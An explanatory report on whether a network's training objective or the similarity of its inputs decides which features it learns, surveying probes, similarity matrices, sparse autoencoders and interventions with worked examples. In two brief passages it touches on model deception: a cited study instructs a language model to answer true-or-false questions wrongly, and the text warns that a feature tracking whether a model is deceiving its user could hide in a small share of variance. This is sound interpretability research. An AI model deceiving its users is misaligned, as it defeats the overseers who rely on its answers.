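# Whether Training Objectives or Input Similarity Determine Which Features Neural Networks Learn

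## The question and the terms needed to state it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the ones its designers want. The designers choose the data and the task, but not which properties of the data the network will track to reach an answer. A network that sorts photographs of animals by species might track fur, ear shape, or the grass in the background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, states that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

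One possibility is that the task determines which features a neural network learns, so the network represents the distinctions that are useful for producing the correct output. Another is that the data determine them, so the network represents whatever makes its inputs similar to one another, independently of the task.

### Layers, representations, features and objectives

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. A representation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit (or "neuron") in the layer, so two inputs can be close together in one layer and far apart in another.

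Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a list should be called a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed the concept across several fields and found that the most permissive sense, common in machine learning, counts any internal state that carries information about something as a representation of it. That sense is enough for the question in this report.

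A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as the colour of an object or the topic of a sentence. Some definitions are stricter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property of the input. Barez and colleagues require that a feature be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Each definition suits the work it comes from, but each also settles part of the present question in advance. The first rules out task-irrelevant features, and the second excludes any property that the network encodes but never uses. The two accounts differ on whether networks are full of such properties, so this report uses the broad definition.

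The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, together with the targets used to compute it. For an image classifier, the targets are labels and the loss measures how far the outputs are from them. For a language model, the target is the next piece of text, and the loss is high when the model gave that piece a low probability. A distinction between inputs is task-relevant if it changes which output gives the lowest loss. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't matter for finding the food, but it would matter if the rat were looking for a place to climb out.

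### The two accounts

According to the objective-based account, only task-relevant distinctions lower the loss, so training should strengthen those and no others. In its strong form, the account predicts that a trained layer will come to resemble the labels and retain no other information.

Even if training gives a network no reason to build up a feature, that feature may not be gone. A label usually contains much less detail than its input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that two networks need only preserve the information in the label to agree on a task, and may differ in which other details they discard. The task therefore sets the minimum information a network must keep, but does not determine what else it keeps.

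The input-similarity account starts with the untrained network. Before training, a layer transforms the raw input more or less arbitrarily, and similar inputs tend to have similar representations. Training then changes these representations, sometimes hardly at all ("lazy" training) and sometimes thoroughly ("rich" training). On this account, large differences among the inputs remain large in the representation, whether or not the task needs them.

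The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when only the labels or only the images change. If we relabel the animal photographs by time of day instead of species, the objective account predicts that the network will learn different features, while the similarity account predicts much the same features as before. If we keep the species labels but make the backgrounds far more varied, the similarity account predicts that backgrounds will take up more of the representation, while the objective account predicts no change, as long as the backgrounds are unrelated to species.

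Neither the training objective nor input similarity seems to determine on its own which features a network learns. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Even before training, a simple classifier could recover all three properties better than chance from the network's upper layers. Training on one property made that property easier to recover and the other two harder, though still possible, so the objective had a visible effect. But the trained networks' representations were more similar to those of an untrained network than to those of networks trained on a different task, as one would expect if much of the initial arrangement survives training. It is still unclear how much each influence contributes, and under what conditions.

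### An example with four inputs

To talk about "how much", one needs a measure. The smallest useful case has four inputs, each with two attributes. Attribute A is either 2 or −2, attribute B is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations occur:

$$x_1=(2,1),\quad x_2=(2,-1),\quad x_3=(-2,1),\quad x_4=(-2,-1).$$

The label is B. $x_1$ is at distance 2 from $x_2$, which has the opposite label, and at distance 4 from $x_3$, which has the same label, so the task conflicts with input similarity.

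A similarity matrix (or kernel matrix) records how every input relates to every other. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$: multiply matching coordinates and add up. For the raw inputs and for the labels the matrices are

$$K_X=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

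Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, compare two such matrices with a standard quantity, the kernel alignment:

$$C(K_1,K_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_1)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_2K_2)}}.$$

Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because these matrices are symmetric, $\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_2)$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $C$ is the correlation between the two matrices. This requires each attribute to average zero over the inputs, as A and B do; with other data, one subtracts the mean first. $C$ equals 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Doubling every number in a layer does not change $C$. Neither does rotating the space, so $C$ does not depend on which neurons carry which attribute.

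For the raw inputs and the labels, the products of matching entries in $K_X$ and $K_Y$ sum to 16. The squared entries sum to 272 for $K_X$ and 16 for $K_Y$, so $C(K_X,K_Y)=16/\sqrt{272\times 16}=1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24.

Write $K_Z$ for the similarity matrix of some layer inside a network. Its target alignment is $C(K_Z,K_Y)$ and its input alignment is $C(K_Z,K_X)$. Here are three layers that a network might end up with, along with the share of the layer's variance that each attribute accounts for:

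| Layer | What it holds | Target alignment | Input alignment | Variance due to A | Variance due to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A at ±2, B at ±1 | 0.24 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| B-only | B at ±1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced | A at ±1, B at ±1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 50% | 50% |

B can be read from all three layers, so each supports a perfect solution. The pure form of the similarity account predicts the copying layer, and the objective account predicts the B-only layer.

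The balanced layer has high alignment with both the input and the target, so the two alignments are not shares of a fixed total. Its input alignment of 0.86 does not prove that training did little. If the layer began as a copy of the input, training has halved the size of A relative to B. This change is visible only by comparing the target alignment, 0.71, with its starting value of 0.24. We can therefore infer little about what the objective contributed from a trained network's alignment without the corresponding figure for the raw inputs or the untrained network.

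### Decodable, used and prominent

"Does the network represent A?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the others.

It can mean that A is decodable, i.e. that a simple classifier can determine A's value from the layer's activity alone. Both attributes are perfectly decodable from the copying layer, where the sign of one coordinate gives A's value, and from the balanced layer. Decoding shows that the B-only layer has lost A, but it does not distinguish the copying layer from the balanced one, although their target alignments are 0.24 and 0.71.

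The word "simple" matters in that definition because a layer can contain information that a linear classifier can't extract. For example, the copying layer contains everything needed to tell whether A and B have the same sign, but a linear classifier fails because no straight line separates $x_1$ and $x_4$ from $x_2$ and $x_3$. Baker and colleagues distinguish the information a state carries from the format it comes in. Their standard example is the eye, where the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear classifier could pick it out only after a lot of further processing.

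The question can also be whether the network uses A, meaning that altering A inside the network changes the output. This depends on what comes after the layer as well as on the layer itself. Suppose the copying layer feeds an output unit that responds only to the sign of B. Flipping A then leaves the output unchanged, even though A is decodable and accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

Real networks contain such cases. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks for sentence tasks can incidentally encode linguistic properties that the task does not need. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen feature (here, truth) from a frozen network. A sparse autoencoder, a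 second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, gave them individual directions to compare. Of the 100 directions the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. They then ranked directions on half of the statements and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing the directions that the two rankings shared flipped 12% of answers, removing an equal number that only the probe weighted flipped 8.5%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

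The figures are in the order the title suggests, but the gap between 12% and 8.5% is modest, and the result comes from a single layer of a single model. (The 27% in the abstract is for a larger set of shared directions.) The result supports the claim that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it does not show that the model leaves the remaining directions unused.

Showing that a network uses a feature is also difficult. Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally rely on, so a changed output is evidence of causal influence but not yet an explanation.

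Finally, the question can mean that A is prominent: it accounts for a large share of the variance in the representation. Lampinen and colleagues measure this by predicting the layer's activity from the feature's value alone. If $\phi$ is the representation with its mean subtracted and $\hat\phi_f$ is the best linear prediction of it from feature $f$, the share is

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi-\hat\phi_f\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}.$$

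For A in the copying layer this gives the 80% in the table.

Prominence is not a reliable measure of importance, and the best evidence for this comes from the same group. They trained a small network to report two independent properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both without error on new strings, and it computed both answers from the layer before the output by the same kind of step. If prominence tracked importance to the output, the two properties should have been about equally prominent in that layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that draws out the consequences, reports that the easy property accounts for over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%.

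Something similar may hold in large language models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a family of internal patterns in its model Claude, which it named the J-space, causally mediates performance on some tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. With the J-space blocked, Claude still interacted normally but lost what the company describes as higher-order cognitive functions. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it is consistent with the small network, where a feature can make up little of the representation and still be necessary.

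A network could in principle use a feature that cannot be decoded. *Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, as the extreme case. Every intermediate state contains the information the computation needs, in a form designed to be unreadable. Such schemes are too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody suggests that ordinary networks work this way, but the example demonstrates that failing to decode a feature does not by itself show that the network doesn't use it.

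The three properties can also diverge during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic properties at 19 stages of training in two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each stage they trained a probe for the property and measured how sensitive the loss was to small shifts of the layer's activity along the directions the probe had found, correcting for what a probe can achieve by memorising words. Decodability usually rose and stayed high. For properties such as part of speech, the loss's sensitivity in the larger model peaked early, mostly between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, and then declined, though not to zero. This sensitivity is not quite the same as use, because measuring it involves no intervention on the property. Still, a probe trained only at the end would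 have found a highly decodable feature without showing that the objective had been most sensitive to it much earlier.

### Why interpretability researchers need an answer

Researchers studying how a trained network works do not have a list of its features to check against. If the training objective determines the features, researchers can draft that list by writing down the distinctions that the right answers depend on, and then look for them in the network. In that case, a prominent feature is a good clue to what the network computes. If input similarity determines the features, the most prominent ones would have appeared under almost any task, and researchers who find them learn about the data.

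Principal component analysis, a common first step, finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In the copying layer, it returns A first, so a researcher who stopped there would describe the network in terms of the one attribute its output ignores. In the binary-digit example, the first two principal components separate the strings into two clusters by the easy property and show no visible trace of the hard one, so a researcher who relied on them would miss half of what the network does.

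Testing each candidate by intervention catches the first mistake but not the second, because researchers can intervene only on features they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and overlooks others that matter just as much to behaviour. The risk is greatest for anyone trying to show that a network lacks some feature, such as a representation of whether it is deceiving its user. Such a feature could account for only a few percent of the variance and still determine the output.

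## How features are identified and what each method favours

Researchers mostly look for features with probes, comparisons of similarity matrices, sparse autoencoders, or interventions on a network's activity. These methods detect different things, so two groups can study the same network without making a mistake and still disagree about whether its training objective or input similarity determined its features.

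### Probes

To probe for a feature, researchers freeze the network, run it on inputs for which they know the feature's value, and record a layer's activity. They then train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the feature from part of the recordings and test it on the rest. If it does well on the test, the feature is decodable from that layer.

A high probe score is little evidence that training produced a feature unless the score before training is also known. In the binary-digit experiment from the previous section, Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read the easy digit from the upper layer of the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The random weights had preserved this feature from the input, so anyone who probed only the trained network would have wrongly attributed it to the training objective.

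Among tens of thousands of units, some will also correlate with any label by chance. To guard against this, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, generated a decoy for each candidate unit, with the same correlations to the other units but no link to the label, and kept a candidate only if it predicted the label clearly better than its decoy. Of the 512 most active sparse autoencoder units for a layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 129 passed as predictors of whether a film review was positive, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10%. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because a unit that tracks dates would also fail a test for sentiment. The 129 that passed carry information about the label, but the model may not use it.

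Probes detect which properties can be decoded from a network's activations. Simple properties of the input often remain decodable in layers with random weights, so researchers who probe for many properties will find plenty that the task doesn't need, which seems to support the input-similarity account. But researchers who probe only for task-relevant properties, and don't test an untrained network, can easily make the opposite error and credit the training objective for properties that were decodable before training.

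### Comparing similarity matrices

To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both, compute a similarity matrix for each, and measure how well the matrices match. They can also compute one of the matrices from the labels or the raw inputs instead of a network. Neuroscientists often use a version based on distances, called representational similarity analysis, to compare networks with brains.

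These comparisons measure prominence, and they do so more steeply than one might expect. Suppose two layers encode the same independent, balanced, two-valued features, each along its own direction, with variances $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in one layer and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in the other. The kernel alignment from the previous section then reduces to

$$C=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2\,\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

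Suppose a layer holds an easy feature with variance 10 and a hard one with variance 1. Its alignment is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, with a layer that holds only the easy feature, and $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, with a layer that holds only the hard feature. Someone judging by these two figures would conclude that the network doesn't do the hard task at all.

Real networks behave much like this. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

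### An easy and a hard feature, learned equally well

The ten-to-one ratio above is roughly what Lampinen and colleagues measured in the binary-digit experiment. Call five of the 32 digits $A, W, X, Y, Z$; the other 27 are noise. The two features are

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2.$$

The network reports both without error, yet their shares of the variance are over 50% and about 5%.

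This result only partly supports input similarity. The easy feature, $A$, is already in the raw input, but if all 32 digits vary equally, it makes up only 1/32 of the input's variance, about 3%. The hard feature makes up none, because it is uncorrelated with every individual digit, and the noise digits account for 84%. Both features therefore ended up far more prominent than they were in the raw input, and the obvious cause is the objective. But the objective rewards the two features equally, so it can't explain the tenfold gap between them.

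Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features comes from learning order. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature keeps growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest. The researchers therefore tried training on one feature to completion before adding the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since the network learns it first anyway, while starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap but did not close it.

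The rest seems to arise because there are more ways to compute a hard feature than an easy one. To tell whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true, a network can check "$X$ or $Y$, and not both", or "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". These methods use different intermediate quantities, whose variance doesn't count towards the hard feature itself. So the researchers also measured the variance due to every combination of the digits that the hard feature depends on. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first.

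How common a feature is and when the network reports it can also affect how much variance it takes up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, though the network was perfectly accurate on both. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to read a string of letters and report eight features of it one after another, features reported earlier generally took up more variance in the layer just before the output. The order of reporting had little effect in the part of the network that reads the string.

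The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Plain convolutional image networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, because colour can be read from a single pixel. Residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first. This preference for shape disappeared when the image contained more objects and each property had only two classes. In the digit experiment, a common optimiser combined with dropout (silencing random units during training) produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end.

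Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that the bias also appears in single units. Most units in the digit network respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one. How far this extends to natural data is less certain. The 2024 paper mentions a concurrent study by Fel and colleagues of residual networks trained on photographs, in which simpler features appeared earlier in training and also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. In such networks, a feature's prominence may therefore be a better guide to how much the network uses it than in the digit network, where the two features matter equally by design.

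Methods that weight features by variance, including similarity matrices and principal component analysis, tend to pick out simple, common and early-learned features. Raw inputs are often already similar in these features, so the methods usually overstate the influence of input similarity. When the task's target is itself simple, the same bias instead raises the measured alignment with the target.

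### Sparse autoencoders

Probing requires naming the feature in advance, and comparing matrices gives a single number. Sparse autoencoders are meant to extract a list of features from the network itself, even under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

The procedure starts with a record of a layer's activity $x$ on millions of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. An encoder turns each $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent:

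$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty drives most latents to zero on any given token. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. Researchers then read the text that activates each latent and try to work out what the latent represents, or have a language model do this.

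Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's loss contains the network's output or its training targets. The autoencoder learns directions that reduce squared error, which favours those that are active often and strongly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this effect on synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. They gave each autoencoder one latent per direction. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

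This is a hard test, with 32 random directions for every dimension. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect recovery in an easier synthetic setting, over a suitable range of $\lambda$. But the harder test shows that a method can achieve good reconstruction while missing most of the features, starting with the rare ones.

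Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten large language models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. This happens because a few positions in the text produce a handful of enormous values, which are often similar whatever the text is about. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

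A sparse autoencoder finds features that are frequent and strong. Like the other methods that depend on variance, it tends to favour the input-similarity account.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

In January 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post raising a more general objection to any method that decomposes the activity of one layer at a time, including principal component analysis. Apollo argued that these methods find features *of the activations*, which explain the statistical structure of the recorded activity, whereas researchers want features *of the model*, which the model's computations rely on. The post supports this argument with four hypothetical cases.

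1. A network takes two input numbers and treats them as unrelated. In the data, however, the two always fall on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activity, and a researcher may think it meaningful, though nothing in the network makes use of it.
2. The activity falls along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 latents cuts the curve into 500 small segments. The later layers, meanwhile, work with 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and fine at a few crucial places. Without looking at the later layers, nobody can tell where the fine divisions belong.
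3. The network represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents will learn "blue square", "red square" and so on, because that needs one active latent per object where separate colours and shapes need two. The penalty in the loss points the same way. If colour and shape lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents cost $1+1=2$, while a single combined latent costs $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.
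4. A layer of ten units approximates $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. The activity alone doesn't reveal which direction counts.

In the first case, layers carry structure from the input that the task does not require, as the input-similarity account claims. If this is common, decomposing activations will produce many features unrelated to the task. But such features may also come from the method alone, so a long list of them is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

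In the discussion under the post, one commenter accepted the four cases as plausible ways to go wrong but thought they did not justify the post's sweeping title. The commenter argued that a layer's activity remains a good place to start because it contains everything the model needs for its prediction. Another doubted how much we can learn about real networks from toy examples. On the third case, a commenter pointed out that autoencoders can sometimes find groups of latents that act in combination, and Apollo's side conceded that autoencoders do not always merge features. If $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs $k^2$ active latents and a dictionary of single properties needs $2k$, so the separate version is sparser from $k=3$ upwards. Apollo's side added that the network might still be using the pairs, so sparsity doesn't show which of the two it uses.

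The most constructive reply concerned the fourth case. Write the layer's activity as $h$ and the output as $y=w\cdot h$. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the activity, i.e. the direction in which a small change of $h$ raises the loss fastest, is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,w.$$

The gradient is a multiple of $w$ for every input. A commenter noted that principal component analysis of the gradients therefore finds the one direction that matters, whereas the same analysis of the activity had found two directions that were not particularly helpful.

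Apollo's own proposals take the same direction. One group of methods brings in information from other layers. End-to-end sparse autoencoders are designed to preserve the model's output as well as the layer's activity, transcoders learn a sparse substitute for a layer's whole computation, and crosscoders decompose several layers together. Attribution dictionary learning uses gradients to weigh latents by their effect. Apollo was also pursuing a more radical option at the time, which was to split the weights, rather than the activations, into parts that are each as simple as possible. The post expresses doubt that any public technique, in its basic version, handles all four cases, and one participant who had optimised for sparse attributions as part of the weight project called the process brittle and painful.

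These alternatives are also biased. A method that scores directions by their effect on the output will miss structure that the network represents but does not use, so its results will tend to agree with the view that training objectives determine which features are learned. Such methods can identify what the network uses, but the older methods are still needed to measure how much else the layer contains.

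### What an untrained network can rule out

If a method finds features of the activations, it should find some even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues tested this on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before their first training step, and on models whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a negative control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

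To score each latent, a language model wrote a description of it and then judged, from the description, which highlighted words in new passages had really activated it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and chess-playing models had also found that autoencoders did better on trained networks.

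A random network can score well because text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is rare. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of sources, most of them zero, and $D$ assigns each a direction. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse sources in new directions, and an autoencoder can find them just as well. These features reflect input similarity alone, because the network was not trained on any objective. The calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments random networks seemed if anything to make their inputs look sparser.

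A clear description of a latent therefore doesn't show that training produced it. But equal average scores don't mean that the trained and random networks contain the same features. Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the randomised models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

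Finding a feature in the untrained network does not show that the trained one ignores it. For example, the word a language model has just read can be decoded from the network before training, and the trained model could hardly do without that information. Training may have strengthened the feature, or connected it to the output, without having created it. Similarly, a feature that becomes prominent only after training may not owe its prominence to the objective, since the digit experiments changed prominence by changing the order of learning. Isolating the effect of the objective requires training networks on the same inputs with different targets.

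Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze its decoder directions or its encoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted versions did nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for reading concepts from individual latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about the model's output while leaving others alone. The last result is the most worrying because it comes from interventions. However, "slightly" meant keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees and leaves considerable room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions.

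### Whether two dictionaries agree

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn different features, which is evidence against the network having one true list of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximise total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Across nine seeds in Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one autoencoder, and many of these had good descriptions.

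Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Autoencoders of the original design, with the $\lambda$ penalty, agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the amount of data matters far more for agreement than for reconstruction. They compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents matched strictly; at 50 million, 29% did.

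Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activity but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that allows a more optimistic reading. In that work, the unstable latents clustered in small subspaces that did recur from seed to seed. These latents also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. On that reading, autoencoders trained from different seeds find the same important regions of the space but draw different axes inside them. Claims about a subspace would then be safer than claims about a single latent, and any count of how many of a network's features are task-relevant would depend partly on the seed. Even if two autoencoders found identical features, that would not show that the network uses them, because both autoencoders are fitted to the same activity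 without regard to what the later layers do with it.

### Interventions

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the network's activity. Researchers pick a direction for the feature, run the network, and then remove the activity along that direction, replace it with the value from another input, or add to it. The later layers then run on the changed activity. If the output changes as expected from the feature's meaning, the network uses the feature.

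In the digit network, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the activity expected when a feature is absent from that expected when it is present, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activity or subtracted them from it. Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped every answer about that feature and none about the hard one. Moving it along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two values lie closer together. Although it accounted for a small share of the variance, it controlled its output as fully as the easy feature did.

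Interventions, like gradients, favour the objective account because they show no effect for features that the network stores but never uses. In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as a representation insofar as its content can be reliably decoded and changing it has the expected effect. This standard is sensible for explaining behaviour, but like the similar definition from Barez and colleagues, it excludes the unused features that the two accounts disagree about.

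An intervention also depends on the method that supplied the direction. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. The top-ranked latents were unexpectedly less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

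The cause was the single dominant direction described earlier. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this direction in infinitely many ways. It usually uses dozens of latents that each point partly along the direction and partly to the side, and the sideways parts cancel out until one of the latents is removed. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the sideways part of a latent, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they checked. So these latents looked important mainly because of how the autoencoder had divided up the signal.

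Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and restoring it afterwards raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the latents' sizes to the TopK objective worked about as well, raising the share from 6.4% to 94.9%. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68% after the dominant direction was separated out. The correction makes the ranking of the most important latents more consistent, but most of the disagreement between seeds has another cause.

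## What training does to the distance between two inputs

In the four-input example, the inputs that lie closest together have different labels. A network can still solve the task with the copying layer by adjusting only the readout (the weights that turn the representation into an output). It can also move the representations into something like the B-only layer, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ coincide because they share a label. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Which solution training reaches depends heavily on how large the initial weights are.

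### Lazy and rich training

Designers usually start a network with random weights and choose their typical size. A network with two hidden units and no nonlinearity is enough to see why the size matters. Its output for an input $x$ is $a_1w_1x+a_2w_2x$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead into the hidden units and $a_1$ and $a_2$ form the readout. Set $w_1=w_2=a_1=s$ and $a_2=-s$, so that the two units cancel and the output starts at zero. Then train the network to output 1 when the input is 1. In very small steps, gradient descent multiplies both of the first unit's weights by some factor $k$ and divides both of the second unit's weights by the same factor. Training ends when

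$$s^2\left(k^2-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)=1.$$

If $s=10$, then $k$ is about 1.0025, and the representation of the input moves from $(10, 10)$ to $(10.025, 9.975)$. If $s=0.1$, then $k$ is about 10, and the representation moves from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(1, 0.01)$. Both networks give the right answer, but the one with large weights has hardly changed its representation, while the one with small weights now relies almost entirely on one unit.

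Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the first kind of learning "lazy training" and gave a general condition for it. Let $f(w)$ be the network's output as a function of its weights, $w_0$ the initial weights and $y^*$ the target. With a squared-error loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa=\lVert f(w_0)-y^*\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

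is much smaller than 1. Here $Df$ measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the weights, and $D^2f$ measures how quickly that response itself changes. When $\kappa$ is small, the output can reach its target before the response has changed much, so the network behaves throughout as if it were linear in its weights. In the two-unit network $\kappa=1/(4s^2)$, which is 0.0025 for $s=10$ and 25 for $s=0.1$.

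Multiplying a network's output by a large constant also makes $\kappa$ small, provided the output starts near zero. Researchers first noticed lazy training in extremely wide networks, but Chizat and colleagues showed that an often unstated choice of scale causes it. A two-layer network that adds up the contributions of its $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt m$ becomes lazy as $m$ grows, but one that divides by $m$ need not. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that the same finite network can train lazily or not, depending on how one scales its output.

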